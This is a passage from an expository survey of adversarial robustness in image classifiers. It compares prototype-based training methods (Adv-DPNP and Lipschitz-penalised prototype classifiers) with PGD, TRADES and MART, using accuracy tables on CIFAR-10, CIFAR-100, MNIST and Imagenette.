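*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Adv-DPNP, that avoids the rescaling problem. Each class has one vector, which serves as both the class's centre, or prototype, and its weight vector in the head. All prototypes have the same fixed length. The loss pulls the features of clean and attacked images towards their class's prototype, and pushes each prototype away from the nearest other prototype. A further term, like the one in TRADES, penalises changes in the prediction under attack.

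Enlarging the features doesn't help here, because it would move them past their prototypes. Pulling attacked features to the same point as clean ones also directly limits how far an attack can move them, at least on the training images. The attacked images update only the extractor, so they cannot move the prototypes out of place.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured the angle between each class's weight vector and its nearest rival. This makes it possible to compare separation with robustness for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, again in a white-box test at 8/255:

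| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean angle to nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.0% | 82.2° |
| PGD training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 73.9° |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 80.3° |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 70.7° |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 95.3° |

The ordinary network has no robustness, even though its classes are further apart than those of the PGD-trained network. Adv-DPNP comes within about one degree of the widest possible separation for ten classes and gains one point over PGD training under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the mean angle between classes rose from 69.4° to 89.9°, while robust accuracy rose from 24.98% to 25.39%. Separating the clusters further may add so little because pixel-space adversarial training can already make clean and attacked clusters coincide on the training images.

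The gain in clean accuracy is more useful. Adv-DPNP was 0.85 points more accurate than PGD training on clean CIFAR-10 images and 1.86 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. It was still almost ten points less accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and over 16 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, so most of the clean accuracy usually lost to adversarial training is still lost.

### Limiting how far the features can move

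Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, work on the extractor itself. Their classifier stores one prototype image per class, and gives a new image the class of the prototype with the nearest features. If an image's features are at distance a from the nearest wrong prototype and b from the correct one, no feature shift shorter than

(a − b) / 2

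can change the prediction. A shift of length t brings the wrong prototype closer by at most t and takes the correct one further away by at most t. With a = 5 and b = 2, for example, the safe distance is 1.5. Dividing it by the extractor's Lipschitz constant L gives a safe distance in pixels, as in the earlier bound.

To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image x to make a neighbour x′, and add this penalty to the loss whenever it is positive:

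‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² − L² ‖x − x′‖²

They then freeze the extractor and train only the prototypes. No step uses pixel attacks. A smaller L does not automatically increase the safe distance, because it also shrinks the distances between prototypes.

This could in principle provide a guarantee, but the trained networks do not have one, and Khan and colleagues call their results empirical. The target L was 0.032, but 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded it. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target. These figures probably understate the problem, since the pairs came from random noise rather than an attack.

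The table compares prototype classifiers with and without the penalty. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The last two columns give the average ℓ2 length of the pixel change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to change the prediction:

| Dataset | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | Change needed, no penalty | Change needed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
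| MNIST | 97.82% | 98.09% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.18% | 76.49% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.40% | 67.19% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the change needed to cause a misclassification and did not reduce accuracy. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, the network kept 52.9% accuracy, while all the networks without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and did not improve robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack, for which the average change needed was well below the common budget of 0.5. Khan and colleagues report that the penalised prototype classifier was the most robust of their six CIFAR-10 networks under PGD, but they did not test it with AutoAttack.

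They also found that prototype heads resisted attacks better than linear heads on the same frozen extractor. This is surprising, because choosing the nearest of several fixed points is itself a linear rule. The squared distance from z to a prototype p is ‖z‖² − 2p · z + ‖p‖², and the first term is the same for every class. The prototypes may place the flat boundaries better. But the attacks on them used a different loss from those on the linear heads, so part of the advantage could come from a weaker attack. Running the same attack on the equivalent linear scores would settle this. Khan and colleagues warn that the choice of attack loss can easily produce misleading results. In early experiments they accidentally included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

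Enforcing the limit more strictly lowers clean accuracy. When Khan and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 100, the share of CIFAR-10 pairs that broke the limit fell from 100% to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 78.12% to 67.00%. On Imagenette, 13% of pairs still broke the limit at the highest weight, and clean accuracy had fallen from 76.36% to 30.69%.
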